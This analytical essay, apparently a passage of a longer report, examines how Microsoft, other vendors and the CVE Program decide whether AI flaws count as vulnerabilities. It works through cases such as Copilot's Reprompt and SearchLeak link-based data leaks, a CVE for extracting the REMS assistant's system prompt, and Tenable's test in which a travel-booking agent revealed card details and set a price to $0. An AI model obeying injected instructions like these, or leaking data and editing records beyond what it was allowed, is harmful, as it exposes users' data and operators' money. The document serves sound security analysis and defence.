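A week after the BleepingComputer article, Microsoft fixed a Copilot flaw that illustrates the top two rows. Researchers at Varonis, a data security company, had reported it in August 2025 under the name Reprompt. HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click* (2026) explains that a link to Copilot can carry a prompt, which runs when the page opens. An attacker could write the prompt and get someone else to click the link. Copilot would then send the attacker details such as the victim's location and recently opened files, and could continue after the victim closed the tab. When a request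 was made twice, Microsoft's safeguard against such leaks blocked only the first.

Reprompt doesn't show that Microsoft was wrong about Russell's reports, although HackingPassion presents both as part of a pattern in which Microsoft dismisses researchers and events prove it wrong. In Reprompt, an outsider supplied the text and received another person's data. Under Microsoft's criteria, that is different from a user reading the system prompt in their own session. The five months Microsoft took to fix Reprompt are a stronger ground for criticism.

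Varonis later found SearchLeak, a related attack on the business version of Copilot. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, it chained three weaknesses. The link again carried a prompt. An image in Copilot's reply then loaded before the page had finished removing dangerous content, and a Bing feature helped the image request get past a rule limiting which sites the page could contact. SearchLeak received a CVE record and a Critical rating.

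SearchLeak required the victim to click on a link, so according to the table it should have been rated only Important. Microsoft rated it higher, which may be because it describes the table as guidance and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

### Does it matter that Claude refused?

To counter the argument about the limits of AI, Russell tried the same methods on Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and HackingPassion reports that it refused all of them. In his view, this showed that Microsoft had validated input poorly, since a competitor with the same kind of technology had done better.

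Claude's refusal of a base64 file of a forbidden type is good evidence that an assistant doesn't have to behave as Copilot did, and that other products can at least try to refuse such files. It is weaker evidence that Claude is immune, because models respond differently to small changes in wording and a method designed for one assistant may need adapting for another. The refusal also doesn't mean that Anthropic, which publishes some of its own system prompts, would have treated a successful attempt as a vulnerability.

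The comparison with Claude doesn't address Microsoft's stated reasons, because Claude's behaviour is little evidence of which boundaries Microsoft had promised to enforce. A shop's chatbot that agrees to write poems is worse at staying on topic than one that refuses, but it hasn't exposed anyone to an attack. The comparison would be relevant to Microsoft's reasons if Claude had refused because the request threatened another person's data, but the public accounts of Russell's reports don't describe such a threat.

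HackingPassion also notes that on 7 January 2026 Microsoft turned on Claude models by default in Copilot for most business customers. This may not have solved Russell's problem, because the upload filter and the sandbox belong to the application around the model, though a different model might behave differently inside them. Repeating Russell's attempts in Copilot with each model would have helped show how much of the difference came from the model rather than the application.

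### What 264 vendors accept

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether Microsoft is unusual. The researchers started with 264 companies on lists of AI products compiled by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for any published way to report a security flaw. They found policies at 168 companies, but no reporting channel at the other 96, not even an email address. Only 48 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

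The researchers recorded which kinds of flaw these policies explicitly put in or out of scope. Below, "authorization" covers actions a person has no permission to take, and "model extraction" means copying a model by querying it.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
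| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Only 14 policies take a position on prompt injection, and even most companies that mention AI take no position on it. Piao and colleagues note that their sample, which consists of companies that sell AI products, leaves out firms that merely offer a chatbot on their website, so it is weak evidence about companies like Eurostar.

Companies generally accept flaws described as a security loss, such as access to someone else's data. They are more divided about flaws described as a technique or an unwanted reply. Prompt injection falls in between, probably because it can lead to either a security loss or an unwanted reply. Five of the nine companies that most actively encourage AI reports will consider an otherwise excluded issue if the researcher demonstrates harm. Priceline, a travel website, considers AI reports case by case and pays if someone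 can exploit the flaw "in a meaningful way". Microsoft's distinction between manipulated output and its security impact is therefore common among companies that have addressed the question.

Piao and colleagues class 115 of the 264 vendors as silent because they accept security reports without addressing AI. A silent vendor may still fix AI vulnerabilities. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has a policy that doesn't mention them, but it has fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Seven companies reject AI reports outright. Tripadvisor excluded its AI systems in December 2018, which is the earliest mention of AI that the researchers found in any of the policies.

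Companies most often exclude an issue because it has no demonstrable impact, a reason they give eight times. They exclude behaviour they regard as normal for a model seven times, issues that can't be reproduced five times, and low-risk issues four times. They say only twice that they can't patch the problem. So the argument that prompt injection is a limit of the technology, which is prominent in the Copilot debate, seems to play a small part in the written rules.

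### The "own session" argument

Google excluded jailbreaks partly for a reason close to Microsoft's, that each one only "impacts a user's own session". It added that preventing them completely might be infeasible. That is a separate argument, because the difficulty of preventing a jailbreak doesn't change whether it hurts anyone else, and matters little if nobody else is hurt.

The phrase "a user's own session" has the same ambiguity as "only the user is affected". Reprompt took place entirely in the victim's own session, but someone else wrote the prompt and received the data. Microsoft's bounty rules avoid this problem by referring to effects on "the attacker" instead of "the user".

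Microsoft's statement about Russell was less carefully worded, excluding effects limited to the finder's own environment. Read literally, this would exclude nearly every properly conducted test, because the bounty rules forbid researchers to access data that isn't theirs. To solve this, Microsoft sensibly encourages researchers to create several test accounts and show that one can reach another's data, much like the test Donald could perhaps have run with two browsers. If Russell had used a document from one account to extract a file from a second, Microsoft could hardly have dismissed the result as limited to his own environment.

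Even with the wording corrected, the argument is less convincing for some jailbreaks. A session limits which accounts and files a chatbot can access, but not what the user does with its answers. A user who obtains instructions for making a weapon may use them to harm other people. This still looks more like a safety problem than a security vulnerability in the usual sense, because no account boundary has been crossed.

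Microsoft covers such cases under a separate heading, where it accepts some reports of harmful content, including content that encourages self-harm and information on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons that is not readily available to the public. It classes these reports as in or out of scope, without a severity rating, based on how detailed the reply was and whether the information was already easy to find. Microsoft can use these criteria to distinguish a jailbreak that yields a workable weapon design from one that yields a rude joke, even if both use the same trick. The prompt injection table doesn't separate the two, because neither jailbreak touches another user's account.

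### Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and HackerOne

Other companies also handle safety reports through separate channels. In 2025 Google had an abuse programme for risks that it considered inherent in a product's features. Anthropic explicitly invited reports about the safety of its models, and Piao and colleagues say it expanded its bug bounty because it believed safeguards would improve with attention. At least one vendor's programme focused on universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. That breadth makes them a better target for a bounty than a single phrase that produces one bad answer.

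OpenAI separates the two kinds of report especially sharply. It is authorised to assign CVE records for flaws in its own products, and its policy for assigning them covers technical flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around its content policies, and directs people to dedicated safety channels for these. It still calls the excluded issues "AI model safety vulnerabilities", so it evidently accepts the word "vulnerability" for a jailbreak but objects to listing jailbreaks in a catalogue of security flaws.

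Its bug bounty policy justifies the separation on the grounds that model safety issues are not standalone flaws the company can fix directly. An engineer can usually correct a missing permission check in one place. Stopping a model from answering a dangerous question may require further training, which can change its behaviour elsewhere, and the model may still answer if the question is worded slightly differently. This is a reasonable explanation for giving such reports to a different team, but it does not imply that they matter less.

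OpenAI also generally doesn't assign CVE records to flaws on its own servers. It reserves them mainly for software it distributes, such as a program that customers install and may have to update. A flaw that let one person read another's chats on OpenAI's website could be very serious and still have no CVE record, so the lack of a record is poor evidence that OpenAI considers a flaw harmless. Microsoft gave SearchLeak a record even though the flaw affected an online service, so a comparison of the two companies' CVE counts would partly reflect their different policies.

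HackerOne runs a platform on which other companies publish their bounty rules. By 2025, HackerOne and its competitor Bugcrowd had both added OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language model applications to their categories. A researcher can therefore label a report as prompt injection even if the company's own rules don't mention AI. The label makes the report easier to file, but it doesn't show whether the company will accept it. Piao and colleagues found 49 vendors in this position.

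Companies could also rate jailbreaks by severity, as security teams already do with other flaws. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for generative AI, rates different kinds of jailbreak. It gives a Medium rating to an "interpreter jailbreak", in which someone exploits a model's ability to run code or use tools to escape its controlled environment. Russell's sandbox commands might at least have been a candidate for a rating under such a scheme, although he did not get out of the sandbox. But a rating for a whole category is only a rough guide, because the same jailbreak could lead to a harmless command in an empty sandbox or to access to a company's internal network.

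### Who draws the boundary?

The companies that write these rules would have to fix the flaws, and in many cases pay for them, so self-interest probably influences the rules. The strongest evidence is the treatment of model extraction, which nine policies accept and one excludes. Copying a model may not affect any other user, but it harms the vendor, and Microsoft rates the theft of a highly confidential model as Critical. Vendors are much less consistent about harmful output, which is more likely to hurt the public.

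Model extraction passes Chen's test, unlike a pirate poem, because the attacker gains something that somebody else loses. Microsoft's exception for it is therefore not quite a double standard, but it shows that "no other user was affected" can't be the whole rule. Microsoft makes an exception when it is the victim, and other operators who use a vendor's model might reasonably ask for the same consideration when a user causes them a loss.

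Piao and colleagues worry more broadly that AI companies are selling products they admit they can't fully fix. They compare this to the old habit among software companies of releasing faulty products and leaving customers to bear the risk. Calling a weakness normal behaviour may be accurate, but it also moves responsibility to whoever uses the product. An operator who reads that jailbreaks are out of scope should not assume the vendor will stop them, and should avoid relying on the model to protect anything important.

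Companies also receive many reports with no security consequences, and AI makes these unusually easy to produce because anyone can type requests into a chatbot until it produces something forbidden. Checking the result may take longer than finding it, because the chatbot may not repeat its answer and the evidence in that answer may be false. Microsoft's bounty rules exclude cases in which a model only appears to run code, and a model can also produce a plausible system prompt that isn't the real one. A security team that investigated every such report would have less time for flaws like Reprompt.

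Some evidence also suggests that vendors are not simply trying to avoid paying. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes with public information about rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for conventional flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. Microsoft had announced more than two years before Russell's case that effects limited to the attacker were out of scope, and had asked people to report them as product feedback instead.

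A company that receives many reports can justifiably limit which ones it investigates urgently and pays for, but the number of reports doesn't determine whether a particular flaw is a vulnerability. Microsoft publicly described Russell's reports as out of scope, but HackingPassion quotes the company as closing the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". Microsoft is entitled to decide what its own programme covers. Saying that the reported flaws aren't vulnerabilities is a claim about Copilot, which other people can check against what the company has promised its customers.

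For the upload restriction, that would mean checking how Microsoft describes it to the businesses that buy Copilot. If Microsoft presents it as a way to keep certain files out, a bypass as simple as base64 encoding breaks an explicit security policy, even if no customer has been harmed yet. If the restriction exists only because Copilot handles some formats badly, Russell found a way to use an unsupported feature, and product feedback was the right place to report it.

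## A public vulnerability record for a leaked system prompt

Microsoft doesn't treat extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, but on 11 November 2026 such a flaw in another company's product received a public record, CVE-2026-126767. The product, OpsTree's REMS, is an AI-powered tool for monitoring software systems and includes a chat assistant. According to the record, a logged-in user could tell the assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its hidden system prompt. The flaw affects every version up to 1.0.0.

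Neel Saurabh Kotnis found the flaw, and the details became public on 20 September. VulnCheck, rather than OpsTree, created the record and rated the flaw Medium, at 4.3 out of 10. VulnCheck is a security company that the CVE Program authorises to assign records. It had published 8,311 records in 180 days, about 46 a day, so it probably can't spend long considering each one. This record links to Kotnis's write-up, VulnCheck's advisory and OpsTree's product page. It includes no statement from OpsTree and lists no fixed version.

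Nobody has reported that the trick exposed another user's data. The record mentions only the prompt itself and how it might help someone prepare further injections. If there is a victim, it is OpsTree or a company that runs REMS.

### How the score reaches 4.3

Version 3.1 of CVSS, the usual severity scale, adds a number for how easy an attack is to a number for the damage it does. For the REMS flaw, the ease of attack is:

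8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

The 8.22 is a fixed scaling factor. The other numbers mean that the attack works over a network (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77), requires an ordinary account (0.62) and doesn't depend on anyone else doing anything (0.85). The damage is:

6.42 × 0.22 ≈ 1.41

Here 6.42 is another scaling factor, and 0.22 is the value for a Low loss of confidentiality. VulnCheck recorded no loss of integrity or availability. The sum is about 4.25, which CVSS rounds up to 4.3.

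If the prompt isn't confidential, the 0.22 for confidentiality becomes zero, and so does the damage score. CVSS then sets the whole score to zero, however easy the attack is. The rating therefore depends on VulnCheck's judgement that the prompt was at least slightly confidential.

CVSS also gives scorers little room to express doubt on this point, because it rates a loss of confidentiality only as None, Low or High. If everything else about the REMS flaw stayed the same, it could not score between 0 and 4.3.

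| Variation on the REMS flaw | Loss of confidentiality | CVSS 3.1 score |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt is not confidential | None | 0 |
| As VulnCheck rated it | Low | 4.3 |
| The same leak from a chatbot that needs no login | Low | 5.3 |
| The prompt contains a password for an important system | High | 6.5 |

VulnCheck also scored the flaw 5.3 under the newer CVSS 4.0, again counting only a Low loss of confidentiality. The leak's possible use in further attacks adds nothing to either score. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, later added its own assessment to the record, rating the technical impact as "partial". This is weak support for VulnCheck, because the only other option on CISA's scale is "total".

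### Is a system prompt a secret?

Microsoft applies its rule to prompts extracted "by interacting with the service or otherwise", with no exception for what a prompt contains. Getting a model to reveal another user's confidential input, by contrast, is a vulnerability, which Microsoft rates Important. The rule on prompts is easy to apply and avoids arguments over individual prompts, but some prompts contain more than instructions. If a developer pastes a database password into a prompt, anyone who extracts the prompt can use the password. Microsoft would presumably treat that as a leaked password, although that isn't in the rule.

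OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* offers VulnCheck less support than its place among OWASP's ten main risks might suggest. It tells developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. The Japanese translation, *LLM07:2025 システムプロンプトの漏洩 (System Prompt Leakage)*, explains that if a prompt contains a password or describes what different users may do, the mistake was to store the password there or let the model enforce the permissions. An attacker can also work out many of the prompt's restrictions from what the assistant refuses to do in conversation.

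The 2026 edition of the list renamed the risk "hidden context exposure". It now covers anything the application gives the model without showing it to the user, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The change is sensible because this material can include documents about other people, which are much more likely to be confidential than instructions for answering questions.

As D'Angelo noted, Anthropic and xAI publish some of their prompts. Publication shows that a chatbot can work safely when everyone knows its instructions, but it doesn't make other companies' prompts public. Many software companies publish their source code, yet stealing another company's unpublished code is still a breach of confidentiality.

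OpsTree kept its prompt hidden, and the assistant apparently had rules that made the prompt harder to reveal, which suggests that OpsTree preferred users not to read it. But that preference isn't necessarily a security policy, since companies also hide things from users because they are untidy or uninteresting.

A practical test is what the owner has to do after the leak. A company has to change a leaked password, and if it leaks customers' addresses, it has to tell the customers and perhaps a regulator. If OpsTree could leave the REMS prompt unchanged with no added risk to anyone, the prompt was hardly a secret in the security sense. If OpsTree would have to rewrite the prompt because users could now get around a restriction, OWASP would say that the restriction belonged in ordinary code.

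This test may be too strict about commercial secrets. A prompt that took months to refine could be valuable to a competitor, and changing it after a leak wouldn't undo the loss. In its record, VulnCheck describes the REMS prompt only as "internal orchestration instructions" and doesn't claim that it had such value. Most of the prompts that Kaya and colleagues extracted from live chatbots were minor variations on standard templates. On this evidence, a rating of None is at least as reasonable as Low.

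### Applying the CVE Program's rules

The CVE Program has detailed rules for deciding what counts as a vulnerability. The current version took effect on 25 August 2026. The rules are written for the organisations that assign records, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). Much of the wording is "should" rather than "must", so CNAs have considerable discretion.

Under rule 4.1.2, the most relevant one, behaviour that doesn't lead to a security impact should not count as a vulnerability. Its examples of a security impact include an increase in the attacker's access, a decrease in availability and other violations of security policy. A REMS user who reads the hidden prompt has gained access to text, so VulnCheck can argue that the flaw qualifies. But if that were enough, revealing any hidden text would count, even a developer's joke in a part of the program users don't normally see. The rule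 makes more sense if the attacker has to gain access to something the product was supposed to protect, so whether the flaw qualifies again depends on whether the prompt was confidential.

Rule 4.1.6 concerns protections that everyone expects to fail sometimes. For example, writing a virus that a virus scanner misses doesn't normally count as finding a vulnerability in the scanner. An instruction telling a model not to reveal its prompt is similar, since a clever enough request may get past it. The rule makes exceptions for a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective" and for a specific vulnerability in how a developer implemented it. Eurostar's filter fits the second exception fairly well, because its server checked only the newest message. Nobody has identified a comparable mistake in REMS.

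VulnCheck might instead rely on the first exception and argue that asking a model to keep a secret is fundamentally ineffective. That is probably too strong as a general claim, because models now refuse most requests to reveal such secrets. Even if it is true, an ineffective safeguard is a security problem only if the information is worth protecting.

An earlier record shows how high a severity score CNAs can give such bypasses. *Multiple vulnerabilities in 1millionbot Millie chatbot*, published in March 2026 by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes two flaws in a commercial chatbot. One let a user evade the chatbot's restrictions by phrasing a question so that the model would carry out a hidden instruction if the answer was "true". The other let an attacker read someone else's conversation if they had its identifier. INCIBE gave the evasion a score of 8.7 under CVSS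 4.0 and the exposed conversations only 7.0.

The need to know an identifier justifies some reduction, but the order still looks wrong. INCIBE rated the evasion as a High loss of confidentiality, although its description is mostly about using the chatbot for unintended purposes at the operator's expense. A second analysis in April, apparently by NIST's vulnerability database, found no loss of confidentiality and a High loss of integrity, according to the change log in CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-4399* (2026). That rating gives a score of 7.5 under CVSS 3.1. Swapping the two losses would give the same score, so analysts can agree on the number while disagreeing about what the attacker did.

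Rule 4.2.3 forbids CNAs from deciding whether to assign a record based solely on the type of technology, including AI. VulnCheck therefore could not reject Kotnis's report merely because REMS uses a language model, and it should not accept a report merely because the attack is a prompt injection. By comparison, if an ordinary monitoring program let its users read a settings file, few people would expect a CVE record if the file contained only display preferences, but most would if it contained passwords.

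The strongest support for VulnCheck comes from rule 4.4.3, under which a CNA that can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort should assign a record anyway, so that people can identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. This is a good policy for a catalogue, since an unnecessary entry usually does less harm than the lack of a common name for a real flaw. But it also means a CVE record doesn't prove that its subject is a vulnerability. Readers of the REMS record can't tell whether VulnCheck was confident or was following the rule for doubtful cases.

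### What CWE-1427 adds

VulnCheck classified the flaw as CWE-1427, the weakness type for prompt injection. One online database lists 29 records under that type, including this one. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used language models to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 and classed only about 0.52% as attacks on AI itself.

CWE-1427 is a subtype of command injection, in which a program wrongly treats part of its input as a command. The official entry describes the consequences as "entirely contextual". If the model can only write text, the result may be an offensive reply, but if the application runs the model's output as code, an attacker may be able to run programs on the operator's computer.

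CWE also uses a pirate poem, as its example of a harmless attack. In an imaginary application, the user enters the numbers of two weakness types and a model explains the difference between them. The attacker adds a request for a pirate-style poem about parrots. CWE calls the attack "not serious" and suggests checking that each input really is a weakness number. That check would work well for this application, but REMS can't use it because a chat assistant has to accept ordinary sentences.

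Another example in the entry is closer to REMS. A user obtains a secret token from a joke-telling assistant's system prompt by asking the assistant to repeat what it knows about the secret. CWE recommends instructing the model to refuse or, better, keeping secrets out of the prompt altogether. The loss is obvious because the token is secret. If the prompt had contained no token, the user would have obtained only a description of a witty assistant who likes making people smile.

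According to the entry, CNAs also shouldn't use CWE-1427 for everything involving a prompt. A different type may be needed if the main concern is that someone put sensitive information in the prompt by mistake, that the application trusted a third party's text, or that the user was jailbreaking the model. If the prompt in the REMS record contained something sensitive, the main mistake may have been putting it there, which suggests a different weakness type. If it didn't, CWE-1427 may fit, but the record's Low rating for confidentiality loss is hard to justify.

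A vulnerability in Eclipse Theia, a tool for writing software, is a much clearer case of the same weakness type. An attacker could put prompt templates in a code repository (a shared folder of program files). When a developer opened the repository, the templates replaced the AI assistant's system instructions. According to the GCVE database, the attacker could combine this with other features to send data out through an image link or to run commands. The record also lists a second weakness type, which covers bringing in functionality from an untrusted source.

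In REMS, the same person typed the injection and read the result, whereas in Theia a stranger wrote the text and a developer suffered the consequences, possibly including the loss of private files. The Theia attacker clearly gains something under Chen's test, regardless of whether system prompts should be secret.

The scores don't always reflect this difference. A record for DeepSeek-Reasonix, a coding assistant, links to a demonstration whose title mentions an instruction file and command execution. The record's CVSS 4.0 score is 5.3, the same as the REMS leak's. A developer deciding which to fix first would learn more from knowing who wrote the malicious text than from the score.

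### One record for every language model?

Rule 4.2.14 applies when a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, each product that uses it insecurely must have its own record. If there is no secure way, all the products that use it must share one record. A CNA that isn't sure should assign separate records.

Prompt injection fits this rule awkwardly. According to CWE, a language model often can't distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones. If that means there is no secure way to use a language model, the REMS flaw should share a record with the same flaw in other products, perhaps including many of the 29 on CWE's list.

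A shared public vulnerability record for leaked system prompts would be nearly useless. It would have to name at least one affected product, but the full list would run to thousands and grow every day. No single supplier could fix the problem, and a company reading the record would learn nothing about its chatbot except that it uses a language model. The record would also mostly duplicate CWE-1427, which already covers the general weakness.

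NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* objects to records of this kind. It argues that properties common to all models don't deserve CVE records, because a record should help people find and fix a particular flaw. It compares a model to a database. When an application passes an attacker's query to a database, the database works as designed, and the flaw is in the application. NVIDIA makes a possible exception for a model that someone deliberately poisoned during training, because that model differs from others in a way people can track.

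The database comparison slightly overrates models, which can't reliably keep data separate from commands. But it suggests that rule 4.2.14 is best read as making "secure" depend on what the developer is trying to protect. There may be no secure way to give a model a secret and let untrusted users talk to it, but a developer can build a secure chat assistant by keeping secrets out of the prompt and having ordinary code check what each user may see or do.

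On that reading, an application that puts a password in its prompt deserves its own record, because its developer had a safer option. An application whose prompt contains only instructions already follows the safer option, and revealing those instructions isn't a vulnerability. VulnCheck's record doesn't give the contents of REMS's prompt, so it's unclear from the record which description fits. VulnCheck could reasonably say that it was unsure and that the rule favoured a separate record in that case, but this would justify assigning REMS a record number more than it would justify the score.

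### The working group's draft guidance

The CVE Program has known for some time that its members disagree about such cases. According to *No CVE, No Problem*, a post by the security company Zafran, the program formed an AI working group in August 2024. The group surveyed its members on which AI cases should receive a record, and on 22 January it told the CVE Board that the results were "surprisingly mixed" (CVE Board, 2025).

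According to Zafran, the group concluded early on that prompt injections that only get past a detection method should generally not receive a record, but those that produce a familiar security problem, such as exposed personal data or hidden functionality, can. This would exclude the Millie evasion if its main effect was to make the chatbot talk about other subjects. It would include the other Millie flaw without any need to mention AI, because reading strangers' conversations is a problem in any product. The REMS prompt is a less clear case. It isn't personal data, but a list of the assistant's internal steps might generously be called hidden functionality.

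By 1 October, the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products, which it presented to the CVE Board (2025). The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications, not models, much as NVIDIA argues. Participants also called for precise guidance on the difference between a vulnerability, a weakness and an exploit. The REMS record shows why the distinction matters. Kotnis had a working exploit, in the sense that his text produced the prompt, and the assistant had a recognised weakness, but neither fact establishes a security impact.

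More recent discussions suggest that CNAs have less patience for doubtful reports. On 30 July, the CVE Program (2026) held an online forum about using AI to find software flaws, and more than 700 people registered. Some of the complaints raised there also apply to reports of flaws in AI. Participants described ordinary bugs presented as vulnerabilities, reports with no demonstrated security impact, and findings that ignored a product's trust model, meaning the developer's assumptions about whom the product must be defended against. If OpsTree had published a trust model specifying whether users may read the prompt, VulnCheck would have had to guess much less.

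The program is also preparing a six-month trial in which leading AI companies can assign records for flaws they find in other people's products. CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires reproducible evidence and human checking. It also rules out assigning a record when untrusted input can reach a flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or lacks "meaningful real-world security relevance". These conditions don't apply to VulnCheck, and they are stricter than the general advice to assign when in doubt. The stricter conditions are understandable, because an AI system that can produce thousands of reports could fill the catalogue with doubtful entries.

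### Who can overrule the record?

The CVE Program's rules don't give the supplier the final decision on whether a flaw is a vulnerability. If a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, CNAs should agree, but there is no matching rule for when a supplier decides that it doesn't. A supplier that is itself a CNA gets the first opportunity to assign a record. If the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses or fails to respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability.

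This could in principle affect Microsoft, which is a CNA for its own products. Someone could publish a Copilot system prompt, cite Microsoft's stated refusal to treat the leak as a vulnerability, and ask the Root to decide. The Root might well agree with Microsoft, but Microsoft's rule wouldn't settle the question by itself, just as VulnCheck's record doesn't settle it for everyone else.

Anyone, including OpsTree, can dispute the REMS record. The parties should first try to resolve the disagreement themselves. If they can't, they must follow the program's formal procedure, which can lead to a "disputed" label and an explanation on the record. A CNA may also withdraw a record after concluding that no vulnerability exists. The REMS record had no "disputed" label on 12 November, but one day is too short to treat OpsTree's silence as agreement.

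At the same October meeting where the CVE Board discussed the AI playbook, participants disagreed about how to handle disputes that never end. Some wanted a group with several perspectives to make final decisions, while others preferred to show both sides on the record and let readers judge. Showing both sides seems better for a leaked prompt, because a leak may matter to a company that put confidential procedures in its prompt but not to one that used a standard template. It would also help to record what kind of information the prompt contained.

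Even if nobody had disputed a record, readers would still need to know how much it had been checked. On 29 October, the CVE Board (2025) noted that the catalogue remains "attestation based", meaning it relies on what CNAs and reporters declare. Participants suggested a separate mark for whether anyone had validated a report. For REMS, the mark would need to treat the leak and any harm from it as separate claims. Anyone with an account and a vulnerable version can check that the assistant reveals its prompt, but checking for harm requires knowing what the prompt was protecting.

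## A travel-booking agent: when the operator bears the loss

An agent that can change business records can cost its operator money, whereas a leaked system prompt may not. In *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), the cybersecurity company Tenable describes building a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for making AI agents without writing code, and then attacking it. The agent could read and edit bookings, unlike Eurostar's chatbot, which could only reply with text.

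Tenable set up the agent in its own research environment with fake names and made-up card details. No travel company ran it, and no customers used it. Because Tenable also chose the agent's permissions, the experiment shows what a badly configured agent allows, but not how many companies have configured theirs this way.

### Three bookings and a free trip

Tenable kept the bookings in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing company files. The agent had separate actions for creating a booking, fetching one to send the customer a summary, and changing details such as the dates or number of guests. It also had a price list for extras such as spa days and private tours. Its instructions required it to verify a customer's identity before sharing information or changing a booking, according to SecurityBrief US.

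When the researchers asked the agent to list the actions it could perform, it refused. They then worded the request to look like the agent's own instructions, and it gave them the full list with descriptions.

The researchers got the card details simply by asking for bookings 23 to 25. The agent returned all three, card details included. Tenable had expected the fetching action to limit users to one booking at a time, but the agent ran it once for each number. The limit would have given little protection anyway, because a user could have asked for the bookings one by one. The booking numbers were also short and consecutive, which made them far easier to guess than long random identifiers.

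The researchers then typed an instruction to change a trip's price from $1,000 to $0. The agent complied because its permission to edit bookings covered prices as well as dates. Tenable calls the result a free trip, although nobody took the trip. In a real business, the loss would depend on whether the payment system took its price from that record and whether an employee noticed the $0 booking.

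### Is the operator a victim?

With real data, the first result would have harmed third parties, the customers whose cards the agent revealed. It would meet nearly any definition of a vulnerability, including Microsoft's "another user" criterion. Whether the request counts as a prompt injection hardly matters. Its wording was ordinary, but it led the agent to ignore its instruction to verify identity. A company that excludes prompt injection from its bug bounty but accepts unauthorized access to data should accept this report.

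Only the operator loses from the $0 trip. Chen's three questions still have clear answers: the attacker is the user, the victim is the travel company, and the attacker has gained a $1,000 discount. The $0 trip also meets the first half of the CVE definition, because changing a record without permission is a loss of integrity. It meets the definitions based on a breached policy too. The travel company may never have written down that customers can't set their own prices, but that rule is obviously implied, and the CVE and ISO definitions both include implicit policies.

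The CVSS score for the price change would also not depend on who lost money. If the agent required no login, the score would be 5.3 for a Low loss of integrity and 7.5 for a High one.

Microsoft's severity table fits this case less well, because its top two rows require another user as the victim, and this attacker changed their own booking for their own benefit. The travel company could count as the other user, since it would hold the Copilot Studio account, but that stretches the wording. Microsoft probably didn't mean to imply that fraud against an operator is harmless, because it rates the theft of its own confidential models as Critical. But a travel company that copied the table's wording into its own bug bounty rules could end up rejecting reports of customers setting their own prices.

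D'Angelo's criteria avoid this problem, because they count an unauthorized change to a booking even if it affects no other customer.

The operator gave the agent permission to edit prices so it could serve customers, but never gave customers that permission. The operator may be to blame for choosing permissions carelessly, but that choice can still be a vulnerability, even if all the software works as intended, because RFC 4949 also counts flaws in how a system is operated or managed.

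### A check outside the model

Press accounts disagreed about whose flaw this was. Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data* called it a critical vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot Studio platform. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* attributed the flaw to how the agent interpreted language, not to the platform's code, and also blamed vague actions and overly broad permissions.

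Petri's explanation is closer to the truth, and its most important part is the permissions. The agent could read every booking and edit the price, but the user should not have been able to do either. The only thing stopping the user from doing both through the agent was the model following its instructions. SharePoint received requests from an agent that was allowed to make them, and could not detect that a stranger was behind them. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone with less authority can get it to misuse its own.

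The agent was instructed to verify identity, but nothing stopped it from fetching a booking without doing so. Stricter wording might not have helped much, since it did little to prevent tool misuse in experiments by Kaya and colleagues.

Tenable recommends finding out which systems an agent can reach, separating sensitive data, limiting which fields the agent can edit, and monitoring users' requests and the agent's actions. Limiting the fields would have prevented the free trip. The agent may still need to change the total when a customer adds a spa day, but ordinary code can look up the price and add it without accepting a figure from the model.

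The advice is less complete on the leaked bookings. Tenable suggests setting permissions according to the agent's purpose, but an agent that serves every customer needs access to every customer's booking. Like a Eurostar chatbot with access to bookings, it would need a booking system that returns only the logged-in customer's trips. Keeping card numbers elsewhere, or masking them as Petri suggests, would protect the cards but leave other customers' names and travel dates exposed.

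A small British business had a check of this kind, perhaps by luck. Hinojosa tells the story in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, and its only source is a Reddit post from February 2026. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to offer a discount and then to keep raising it. At 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code, but the ordering system didn't accept it. The customer put the code in the comments of an order worth more than £8,000 and paid a deposit anyway. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

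### The $1 Chevrolet

In December 2023, Chevrolet of Watsonville, a Californian car dealership, had a ChatGPT-based chatbot on its website, supplied by the software company Fullpath. A visitor, Chris Bakke, told the chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer, with "no takesies backsies". He then said he had $1 to spend on a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, an SUV worth about $58,000, and the chatbot agreed to the deal. Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT error offers customer a Chevy for $1* reports that Bakke closed the chat and didn't pursue the offer. The dealer removed the chatbot, according to The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1*.

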